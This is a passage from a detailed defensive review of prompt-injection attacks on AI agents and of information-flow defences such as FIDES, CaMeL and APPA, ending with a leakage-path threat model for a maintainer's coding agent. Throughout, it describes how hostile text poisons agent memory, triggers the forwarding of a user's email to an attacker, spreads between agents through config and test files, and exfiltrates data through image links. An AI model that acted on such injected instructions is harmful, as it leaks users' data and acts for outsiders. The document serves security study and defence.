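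In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured the stages. They built 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and Slack, and ran them with five memory systems. In each run, they added hostile text to one tool response in one session. Every later session started with an empty context, so the text could affect it only through memory. The results below come from 93 sequences that each stay within one kind of work, run with GPT-5.6-Luna and unrefined hostile text.

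| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored the text in some form, so the differences between them arose mostly at retrieval. Graphiti keeps full records of past sessions but returns only short facts drawn from them. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the hostile text was in the full record word for word but not in the facts returned.

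Having a lot of honest material already in memory gives some protection. The researchers filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, in longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. The agent then acted on the text in at most about 5 per cent of later tasks, and never did with Letta, but 45 per cent of runs with Memora still included at least one harmful action.

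*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studied a more targeted attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction, which the assistant may store in memory. If it does, nothing happens until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, perhaps months later. The assistant then forwards the user's message to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory system, and in 15 to 85 per cent with GPT-5-mini.

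These rates are much higher than those in *MemoryDojo*, but the two studies used different methods. Das and colleagues refined each email against the target and measured success only when the user raised the chosen subject, whereas *MemoryDojo* counted every later task. Das and colleagues' results for two of the memory systems also varied widely when they shuffled the harmless sessions and repeated the test 20 times.

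Saving a text to memory can also give it more authority. A hostile email first reaches the model as a tool response, which developers increasingly train models to distrust. If the agent saves the email's content to memory, some harnesses later place it in the system message, the role with the highest weight. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two real agents and found that Hermes, which copies its memory into the system message at the start of every session, was considerably easier to poison than OpenClaw. It concludes that the agents that write and retrieve memories most freely are also the easiest to poison, although this freedom helps them with long tasks.

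### Messages relayed through another agent

If the maintainer splits the work between an agent that reads public issues and one with access to private data, the first agent's summary can still contain a stranger's instruction. The second agent then receives that instruction from an agent it works with.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried to measure how often this works. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, including an orchestrator that divides the work and a compliance agent that checks the results. They tested 14 types of attack with 50 texts each. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for attacks through tool outputs and 19 per cent for attacks typed by a user.

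The method limits what can be concluded from these numbers. The researchers ran each attack on three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest rate. They also reworked texts that failed in early rounds. All three models date from 2024, and all the results come from one system. The headline figure of 67 per cent of agents being vulnerable represents four agents out of six. It is also unclear whether the 31 per cent figure applies only if the attacker has already taken over the first agent, which makes a large difference to the risk from an outsider.

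The results for defences need similar caution. Signing each message and recording its origin reportedly cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. The reason given is that injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But an agent misled by a hostile document can validly sign its own misleading message, so the signature alone does not explain the improvement. The reported success rate with all four defences in place is 4.2 per cent, although the rates given for the four categories of attack average about 3.2 per cent. The study is reasonable evidence that instructions can pass between agents, but its figures are weak evidence of how often this happens.

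*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also supports this mechanism, with 2,250 trials on OpenClaw using five models. A single message led an agent to write hostile instructions into its own configuration file. The agent then loaded these instructions at every start and passed them on to other agents in shared chats. The overall success rate was 63 per cent, and some chains reached five agents in succession. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations examined had the necessary controls switched on.

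An instruction can spread even between agents that exchange no messages. In *CARI* (2026), a coding agent planted an instruction in a software test file it wrote. A fresh agent ran the file, followed the instruction and planted it in a new file for the next agent. With all three models tested, the chain reached the experiment's limit of five steps. The paper presents this as proof that such a chain is possible, but does not estimate how often one would last that long.

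The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to spread ideas through a team of six coding agents by instructing one agent to win the others over to a cause. The causes ranged from protecting whales to the supremacy of AI over people, and the harmless ones spread more easily than the harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to AI supremacy, while three other models were not. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, who had to pass the idea on, few of the others took it up. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

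The experiment tested open persuasion but not instructions that look like ordinary work. The warning might protect less well against such instructions, because a request to run one more command during a test is harder to notice in a coding project than a request to adopt a new ideology.

An attacker may also change which agent receives a task. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the spread of content and cites evidence that an orchestrator can be led to call unsafe agents or functions even when the individual agents resist the harmful request. Testing each agent separately would miss this too, because the fault is in the choice of agent.

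### When outputs return as inputs

The path from a stranger's issue to an agent's outward action often loops back, because the agent later reads what it wrote. For example, the maintainer's agent reads an issue and adds a paragraph to the documentation. The next week, it reads the documentation before answering another issue. If the first issue shaped that paragraph, the stranger influences the agent again, this time through the project's own material.

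Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that agent systems differ in structure from traditional software supply chains because an agent's effects can become later inputs, making the agent both a consumer and a supplier. In a traditional chain, components depend only on earlier components, so a reviewer can start with the original suppliers and work forward. With agents, the reviewer has no fixed starting point and may need to recheck a document that was clean last month because the agent has since edited it.

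Text can also lose the signs of where it came from when an agent reposts it. GitHub Next's filter admits or hides content based on its author's relationship to the project. It would hide a stranger's post, but if the agent copied a sentence from that post into a comment under the maintainer's account, the filter would admit the comment.

*MemoryDojo* measured such a loop. The study separated the memory entries that the hostile text first created from those that later sessions wrote. To keep old memories from simply being copied forward, the researchers left retrieved memories out of the record of each new session, so hostile content could reappear in a new entry only through something the agent had done or written. This happened in all five systems. With A-MEM and refined text, about 63 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one of these newer entries.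 Deleting the original entry would have left the newer ones in place. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several entries in agreement may also make the instruction look like an established rule.

### Whether longer attacks fail more often

An attack with many steps can fail at any of them. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the whole attack succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. An attack with three steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time would therefore succeed about 51 per cent of the time. If 43 per cent of hostile tool outputs misled one agent, and 31 per cent of misled agents misled the next, about 13 per cent of attempts would mislead the second agent.

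Some of the evidence fits this. With Graphiti, the agent retrieved the unrefined hostile text in 33 per cent of later tasks and acted on it in 23 per cent of those, or about 8 per cent of all later tasks. Lee and colleagues found that fragments with fixed wording succeeded only 5.1 per cent of the time. In *AgentWorm*, chains weakened mainly because models changed the instruction when they copied it.

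But an attack that stays in place has many chances to succeed. The 8 per cent with Graphiti is a rate per task, and the agent acted on the text at least once in 25 per cent of whole runs. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. An attack that works one time in 20 would then have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. This overstates the risk, because real attempts are not independent and an agent that ignores a memory once will probably ignore it again in a similar task, but the Graphiti figures show that the risk does rise with repeated attempts.

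Attackers can also tailor their text to the later steps. In *MemoryDojo*, the agent was more likely to obey unrefined text in the session where it arrived than in a typical later task, as the objection predicts. After the researchers refined the text to survive storage and retrieval, the agent was more likely to obey it in a typical later task with all five systems. With Letta, for example, the agent obeyed in 26 per cent of the original sessions and 46 per cent of later tasks.

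The reliability of an attack chain depends on how many of its steps rely on a model's judgement. In the 0DIN demonstration, the model had to decide to run the setup command. After that, the script, the DNS lookup and the final command were ordinary software, which does the same thing every time. Adding another download would have made the chain longer without making it noticeably less reliable. Similarly, an agent that passes on a link to a web page delivers the attacker's exact words, while one that retypes an instruction may garble it.

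Finally, an attacker may have no shorter route, so even a long attack that works only occasionally is useful. In the 19 tool chains that Zha and colleagues confirmed, the last tool alone never produced the harm.

The multiplication does help a defender who can make one step fail reliably. Das and colleagues tested a rule that blocks saving to memory once the assistant has read the inbox in a session. The rule cut their attack's success rate to 5 per cent or less with every memory system and both models, without changing the models. But the assistant could no longer remember anything useful from those sessions, such as a new contact's details.

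## Tracking where data came from and what it may influence

The rule against saving to memory depends only on where the text in the assistant's context came from, not on what the emails contain. Information-flow control extends this idea to a whole system. It attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels when data mixes, and checks them before an action takes effect.

The theory is decades old. In 1976, Dorothy Denning showed how to order and combine labels in a lattice so that secret data flows only to places cleared for it. Kenneth Biba, in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, applied similar reasoning to integrity, to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a strict standard under which one group's actions must have no effect on what another group sees.

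### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt these ideas to agents. A label has a confidentiality part, which records who may read the data, and an integrity part, which records who could have influenced it. In the simplest version, data is either public (L, for low confidentiality) or secret (H), and either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Mixed data takes the more restrictive value of each part. With ⊔ for combination, a stranger's public issue and a colleague's secret file give:

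(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H)

Anything an agent writes using both untrusted and secret data is untrusted and secret. More detailed labels list who may read the data and who could have written it. If Ana, Ben and Chris may read one file, and Ben, Chris and Dana may read another, only Ben and Chris may read a text that draws on both. The text's list of possible writers includes everyone who could have changed either file, because any of them could have influenced the text.

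A system satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs never changes anything a public observer can see. The integrity version requires that changing untrusted inputs never changes a trusted output. An agent that sorts issues can't meet the integrity standard because it must treat different issues differently. Practical systems therefore allow controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the two main ones. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose.

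### The maintainer's agent under a simple policy

Costa and colleagues give two example rules. The first allows an action with consequences only if the tool call and its arguments are trusted. The second allows a tool to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

The table shows how both rules apply to the maintainer's agent, under two assumptions. The first is that only the project's team can change the private file. The second is that fetching a web page counts as sending data, because the address can contain data, but doesn't count as an action with consequences.

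| Proposed action | Request only (T, L) | After a public issue (U, L) | After a private file (T, H) | After both (U, H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the maintainer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fetch a public web page | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked: secret | Blocked: secret |
| Edit the private repository | Allowed | Blocked: untrusted | Allowed | Blocked: untrusted |
| Comment on a public issue | Allowed | Blocked: untrusted | Blocked: secret | Blocked: both |

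In both GitHub demonstrations, the agent had read private data and a stranger's issue before it published anything, so either the confidentiality rule or the integrity rule would have stopped the leak. The confidentiality rule limits where the data can go, but it doesn't prevent a hostile issue from steering the agent. The integrity rule also stops harms that involve no secret, such as a forged approval.

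The maintainer asked the agent to read issues and then update the documentation, but the integrity rule forbids the update once the agent has read one issue. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) proves that labels of this kind can only stay the same or become more restrictive as an agent reads, so further reading cannot lift the block. After reading one issue and one private file, the agent in the table can only answer the maintainer.

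### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, deals with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It develops Willison's dual-LLM pattern of 2023. In that pattern, as Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, explain, a privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. Suppose the maintainer asks for a summary of the open issues in the team's private channel. CaMeL would proceed roughly like this:

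1. The privileged model receives the maintainer's request and the list of tools, with nothing from outside. It writes a short program that fetches the issues, summarises each one and posts the summaries to the channel.
2. An interpreter, a program that carries out code line by line, fetches the issues and stores them as values. The privileged model does not see their contents.
3. Where the program needs somebody to make sense of the text, the interpreter passes an issue to the quarantined model, which returns a summary as another value.
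4. Each value carries its provenance, and a value made from others inherits theirs.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the provenance of the arguments against a policy. The policy might accept a message body that came from an issue but refuse a recipient that did.

A hostile issue can distort its own summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the issue.

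The protection weakens once a value leaves the program. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provenance markers disappear when a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, which could happen if the maintainer asks a follow-up question about the summary.

### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. It hides a tool result from the model only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The harness stores the hidden result in a variable and gives the model the variable's name. If the maintainer asks the agent to send the latest issue to a colleague, the model can pass that name to the email tool without reading the issue. The decision to send and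 the choice of recipient are then trusted, and only the email's body is untrusted.

When a task depends on what a variable contains, the model can open the variable, which gives the context the variable's label. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. FIDES adds the format to the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text can carry a whole instruction. A policy may then let a one-bit answer influence an action even though it came from an untrusted issue, which amounts to a small endorsement written into the policy in advance. The answer can still be false, and small answers add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

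FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that moves directly into an outgoing message, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls or in what order. Costa and colleagues chose it because full noninterference would essentially ban every publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal language for agents, objects that an attacker can leak data efficiently through control, and that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. The objection matters for language models because any text can serve as either.

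FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted. A poisoned description from an MCP server would therefore get a trusted label, and the integrity rule would not block the actions it led to.

### What the policies cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With policies enforced, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. With policy checks off, its extra mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. These results are from 2025, and the models tested are now old.

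Later tests of CaMeL show strong security and a heavy loss of usefulness. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) tested it on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks but scored only 31.0 per cent for usefulness on ordinary tasks, and took 26.6 seconds per run. Zhou and colleagues also found a low completion rate when they ran CaMeL with 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal offer a competing system, and Zhou and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, ELBA.

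| Tasks completed, out of 21 | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA without policies | ELBA with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Twenty-one tasks are too few to establish small differences between the two systems, but ELBA's lead with policies on was clearer in further runs that paired each task with attacks. Switching policies on causes a large drop for both systems.

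ELBA has the agent write programs in Haskell, where a program's type limits its effects, such as writing a file. A checker rejects programs of the wrong type before they run. To control information flow, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs. The policy, which goes back to Biba, lowers a model's privileges to those of the data's source when the model reads untrusted data. A sub-agent that reads a stranger's message keeps its tools but may use them only as far as its new label allows, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools. ELBA's more flexible approach probably explains much of its lead, but it also makes ELBA about three times as slow as CaMeL.

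Even without policies, all four models resisted all 105 of the benchmark's attacks, so the standard attacks can no longer show whether a defence works. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's whenever it read planted text. In 735 runs per model, 114 to 310 attacks succeeded without policies, and none did with them. The share of tasks completed fell from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent. This is better evidence for the policies than the standard test because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, though the policies must still cover the harm in question.

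### Sealed data and disposable branches

Odersky and colleagues also check programs before they run, but focus on protecting secrets. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes Scala code, and a type checker tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. The agent receives secret files in a sealed wrapper. Its code can process the contents only with functions that the compiler can prove have no access to files, the network or anything else outside, and the result stays sealed. If the agent prints a secret, the user sees the text on a separate channel and the agent sees a placeholder.

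The researchers ran 131 trials with each of two models. Most were ordinary tasks with planted attacks, and 11 were direct requests for secrets. No secret reached the agent's output with the wrapper on, but without it secrets appeared in two trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. With the wrapper on, the agents still completed 99.2 and 90.0 per cent of the tasks respectively, partly because they could send sealed text to a trusted local model for summarising. Writing typed programs had little effect on general benchmark results, which rose slightly on simulated customer service and fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent on software repairs.

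TACIT reduces usefulness much less, but it also guarantees less. A hostile issue can still influence the agent, though it cannot make the agent exceed its capabilities. The type checker also does not cover outside commands that the agent may run, so the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, gives the agent ways to continue when labels block useful work. One is a disposable branch, in which the harness copies the agent's state into a child that reads the untrusted issue and takes on its label. The child can return only values that fit a fixed format, and the parent's label and transcript stay unchanged. A misled child can still return a false value in the right format, so treating its answer as trusted is a separate decision that someone has to build into the policy.

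APPA also checks the label a call would produce, not just the current one. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. Checking only the context before that call would reveal nothing secret, and the label would change only after the tool had sent the email.

Kravchenko and colleagues report usefulness between 64.2 and 91 per cent on two sets of tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. If those runs were a random sample of independent attempts, attacks could still succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time.

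### Following influence through rewritten text

Classical tracking labels values in a computer's memory with their source and copies the label whenever a program copies the value. Labels cannot be followed through a language model in this way, because the model can summarise or translate a passage without keeping any of the original wording. Text can also influence a choice without contributing any words to the result. For example, if an issue claims that all reports must go to a new address, the agent may switch tools and send a report that contains nothing from the issue.

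A system can assume that everything in the context influences everything the model writes next, as Costa and colleagues do in FIDES. This is safe, but it makes labels spread fast. A system can instead estimate what had an influence, which blocks less but can be wrong. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much information flows between labelled tokens and leaves the final decision to a language model.

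Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, trace influence inside the model. Their detector uses attention weights, which reflect how strongly each part of the output draws on each part of the input, to find the passage that guided a tool call. The system then checks whether whoever supplied the passage had the authority to guide that action. It caught 93.4 per cent of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of legitimate ones. It needs access to the model's internals, so it suits model providers and companies that run their own models.

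Even a perfect record of what influenced an action does not show that the action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false memory, which can cause an action without providing any support for it.

### NeuroTaint: an audit after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it looks for traces of earlier untrusted text in the action's arguments. It checks first for exact markers that it planted in the text, then for shared wording, and finally for similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it replaces the untrusted text in the log with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. It also stores origin labels with memory entries, so a note saved on Monday can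 still be traced to its source when the agent retrieves it on Thursday.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a test set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted text reaches or influences a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. It found 37 of the 40 cases in which the text changed a decision without leaving content behind. Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrase.

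A version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms on the same set, but the comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence. FIDES is designed to block risky paths whether or not anything harmful travelled along them, so many of its false alarms are expected. Also, 40 of its 92 misses come from four frameworks in which it never raised an alarm, possibly because of how the researchers connected it.

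The main results used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7 per cent of the labelled cases, apparently in part because the stronger model refused some attacks before they reached the sensitive action. An audit after the run can help trace a leak or find a poisoned memory entry, but it can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

### Agent-Sentry: learning what normal runs look like

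Agent-Sentry works during the run. Sequeira and Iqbal start from the observation that an agent built for one purpose tends to repeat the same patterns. The system records where each argument of each tool call came from, and passes a proposed action through up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of tools and the sources of the arguments with earlier runs, without interpreting the retrieved text. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on.
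2. A list of known values, such as recipients and account numbers from harmless runs, settles some of the remaining cases if the value also came from a trusted source.
3. A language model compares what is left with the user's request.

Tracking where a value came from helps when the value is legitimate only in some cases. In one test, the same email address is a proper recipient when the user asks to write to that person, but an attacker's target when the request comes from a planted instruction. A simple list of approved addresses would either block the user's email or allow the attacker's.

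The results depend heavily on what the researchers fitted the system to. Their own test set has 3,299 ordinary runs and 2,081 successful attacks. There are 126 runs from AgentDojo and 544 from AgentDyn.

| First check, and what it was fitted to | Test runs | Ordinary runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier, other runs from the same set | Researchers' own set | 96.4% | 96.8% |
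| Learned classifier, researchers' own set | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Hand-made rules, researchers' own set | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Hand-made rules, other runs from the same set | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Hand-made rules, the test runs themselves | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last row, where the system was tested on runs it had already seen. The row above it gives a fairer estimate for those benchmarks. The second and third rows are closer to the results a new deployment might get before collecting its own runs.

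Where attacks are rare, even a system with the best figures would block far more ordinary runs than attacks. If 10 runs in 10,000 were attacks, a system with the first row's error rates would block nearly all 10 and about 360 ordinary runs.

Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from, and hostile text may influence that report. It checks whether a value attributed to the user appears word for word in untrusted text, but a reworded value could pass that check. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their checks reduce this reliance without removing it.

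### When the plan has to come from the issue

If the maintainer types "do what this issue asks", CaMeL can't write the full program in advance, because the request doesn't contain the steps. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls is right for every possible issue. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a finding from AgentDyn that CaMeL completed none of the paper's open-ended tasks of this kind.

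Forbidding agents to take instructions from what they read would be too strict. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent that has to summarise an issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both. The first issue has changed the agent's task in a way that helps the user. They argue that this differs from an injection in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

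The maintainer could read the issue and restate the task, for example "correct the broken link in the installation guide". The plan then comes from a trusted request, although the maintainer has done some of the agent's work. An isolated model could instead pick from a fixed menu, such as correcting a typo, adding a label or doing nothing, but then the agent can't handle anything off the menu. For everything else, someone has to endorse the issue's text or approve the actions that follow from it.

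### Who may endorse an issue, and for what

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that can ask the user either to endorse untrusted text or to approve a single tool call. Endorsing the text keeps the context trusted, so the agent can continue without further questions about it, while approval covers only that call. Prudentia chooses whichever option should interrupt the user less. Endorsement avoids more interruptions in a long task, but it also allows every action the text leads to, including ones the user didn't foresee. For releasing private data, Prudentia asks about individual calls, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

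APPA ties each approval to the exact call, including its arguments. The approval doesn't change any labels or carry over to the next call. A person, a fixed rule or a second model can approve a call, within limits the operator sets beforehand.

The issue's author can't endorse the issue, and the model that has just read it shouldn't either. Whether a separate classifier should be able to is less clear. *Agent libOS* (2026), which enforces permissions and data flows without requiring a trusted plan, lets classifiers veto an action or refer it to someone else, but not allow it. This limit is sensible because an attacker who deceives such a classifier still can't get an action past the other rules, whereas the language model in Agent-Sentry's third check can let an attack through.

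A person who endorses data should already have the right to take the actions that the endorsement permits. If a volunteer who may label issues but not change code could endorse an issue for a coding agent, the agent would again become a confused deputy, because the volunteer could use it to change code.

*Agent libOS* draws on earlier work that classifies releases of secret data by what is released, who may release it, where and when. The same questions apply to endorsement. For example, the maintainer might endorse the raw text of one issue, as it stood that morning, as a reason to edit the documentation folder and open a pull request. The endorsement would expire once that pull request exists. It would not cover linked pages or later edits to the issue, and it would not justify opening the private repository or using the shell.

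A harmful change can still fit within those limits. If the issue contains an instruction to replace a download address in the installation guide with the attacker's, the edit is in the right folder and follows from text the maintainer endorsed. The label check would allow it, so the pull request's reviewer has to notice the new address.

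## Analysing one deployment from end to end

The maintainer can only label, block or review what somebody has noticed. If nobody knows that the agent's shell can read a publishing key, no policy will protect that key. The following procedure gathers such facts for a whole deployment and uses them to decide what to change:

1. List every part of the system and who controls it.
2. Mark the entry points.
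3. Record each part's authority, whether or not the task needs it.
4. Draw the flows between the parts, including those that return later through memory.
5. List the outward actions.
6. Find the paths that join an entry point to a harm.
7. Choose where to cut those paths.
8. Test the cuts.

### Parts, entry points and authority

The maintainer's request is still to summarise recent issues and update the documentation. Suppose the agent also reads the README of a package the project depends on, gets the latest version number from a package registry's API, and uses a documentation skill from a marketplace. The project's continuous integration (CI) system automatically builds and tests each change. The maintainer's computer holds a copy of the CI credential, the key this system uses to publish releases.

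| Part | Who controls it | What it can read or do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Its developer | Writes text and proposes tool calls |
| Harness | The agent's maker; the maintainer chooses the settings | Runs tool calls, saves and reloads memory |
| GitHub tools | GitHub; the maintainer issues the token | Read issues and the private repository, post comments, push changes |
| Shell | The maintainer | Opens any file and contacts any address that the maintainer's account can |
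| Documentation skill | The stranger who published it | Gives the model instructions and runs its own script through the shell |
| Dependency | Its own maintainers | Supplies a README |
| Registry API | The registry company; package authors write some of the text | Returns version numbers and descriptions |
| CI system | The maintainer configures it; a hosting company runs it | Runs the code that the agent pushes, with the CI credential |

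To fill in the last column, the maintainer should check the token's settings and try out commands in the agent's shell. Reading the request is not enough, because it mentions only public issues and documentation, while the token also covers a private repository. Chen and colleagues list nine kinds of resource that an agent may reach: files, the shell, the network, browser sessions, credentials, cloud services, code repositories and their build systems, memory, and physical devices. One tool can give access to several of these, as the agent's shell does here with at least files, the network and credentials.

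The deployment has four entry points: the issue, the dependency's README, the API response and the installed skill. Only the skill brings in code as well as text.

### Flows and exits

All four entry points deliver text to the same model context, so the drawing has four arrows that meet there. It also needs arrows back to the context from saved notes and from documentation the agent has edited. Without them, a later session that opens only the private repository would look free of outside influence. Memory doesn't count as a fifth entry point here, because any untrusted content in it came through one of the four.

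The agent has three exits, or outward actions that can carry data: posting a comment, making a network request and pushing a change to the public repository. The maintainer should count displaying a linked image as a network request, though it is especially easy to miss. *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's 2026 talk at the TROOPERS security conference, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that the company Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025. An email containing invisible instructions sat in the inbox until the user asked for a summary of recent messages. Copilot then produced an image link with sensitive text in its address, and the user's browser sent that text out when it loaded the image. Microsoft has since fixed the problem.

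### Twenty-four leakage paths

A leakage path in this example is one choice of entry point, secret and exit. For instance, an instruction in the dependency's README could lead the agent to read the CI credential and post it in a comment. The two secrets are the private repository and the CI credential. If every entry point can influence access to both secrets, and both can leave by every exit, the number of paths is

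4 entry points × 2 secrets × 3 exits = 24.

They are all connected here because one model context receives all the text, and the same run can use all the tools. If ordinary code instead read the API response and passed only a valid version number to the agent, an attacker could no longer use that response to give the agent instructions, and 18 paths would remain.

By the same multiplication, a new entry point would add 6 paths to the deployment, a new exit 8, and a new secret 12.

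The count does not measure probability. Some paths are much easier to exploit than others, and a single path can have several routes, such as one within a session and another through memory, and stays open as long as any of them is open.

### Choosing the cuts

Schneider recommends drawing an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. In this deployment, a leak requires an entry point, a secret and an exit, and any option of each kind will do. To make the leak impossible, the maintainer therefore has to remove all four entry points, both secrets or all three exits.

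| Change to the deployment | Leakage paths left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Uninstall the skill | 18 |
| Block network requests | 16 |
| Remove access to the private repository | 12 |
| Remove access to the private repository and block network requests | 8 |
| Remove access to the private repository and the CI credential | 0 |

Removing the two secrets requires the fewest changes, but the better reason to remove them is that the task needs neither. Removing all the entry points or all the exits instead would leave the agent with no task to do.

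This choice also agrees with recent guidance from OWASP, a community that publishes free security advice. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" when an application has more access or independence than is safe. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) weighed its latest list of risks for language-model applications against thousands of real incidents, and excessive agency now ranks third.

The maintainer can remove access to the private repository by issuing a token that covers only the public one and deleting any local copy that the shell could open. Removing access to the CI credential takes more work, because the maintainer has to move the key off the computer where the shell runs and also keep the CI system from using its own copy on changes that the agent pushes. If the CI system can still use the key on those changes, a hostile issue could lead the agent to add a line to a build script,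 which the CI system would then run with the key available. The agent would never have held the key, so reviewing only the agent's permissions would not reveal this path.

Schneider also suggests giving each control in the tree an estimated failure rate, then switching controls off one at a time to see how much the risk rises. This helps with controls that only sometimes work, such as a filter for hostile text. The rates in the talk, such as about 85 per cent of injections blocked by a filter, are illustrations, so a maintainer would need to measure the rates in the actual deployment over repeated attempts.

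### What survives the cuts

Even with both secrets out of reach, the four entry points and three exits form 12 paths by which an outsider can influence the agent's actions. An issue can lead the agent to push a false installation step, a README can lead it to post a misleading comment under the maintainer's name, and a network request can fetch a malicious program. An attack can also do damage without a secret or an exit, by deleting files. In the example that opens Chen and colleagues' review, a hidden instruction tells the agent to steal credentials and then delete the folder that holds the project's version history.

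The maintainer can reduce these risks by letting the agent push only to a separate branch, which a person reviews before merging, and by approving each comment before the agent posts it. Both measures depend on somebody reading carefully. Neither restricts network requests, so the maintainer must also limit those to a list of permitted addresses or block them completely.

A result of zero leakage paths also covers only the listed secrets. A shell with the maintainer's full rights can probably also open saved browser passwords and login keys for other machines. Running the agent in a container that holds only the public project is safer than trying to list everything of value on a personal computer.

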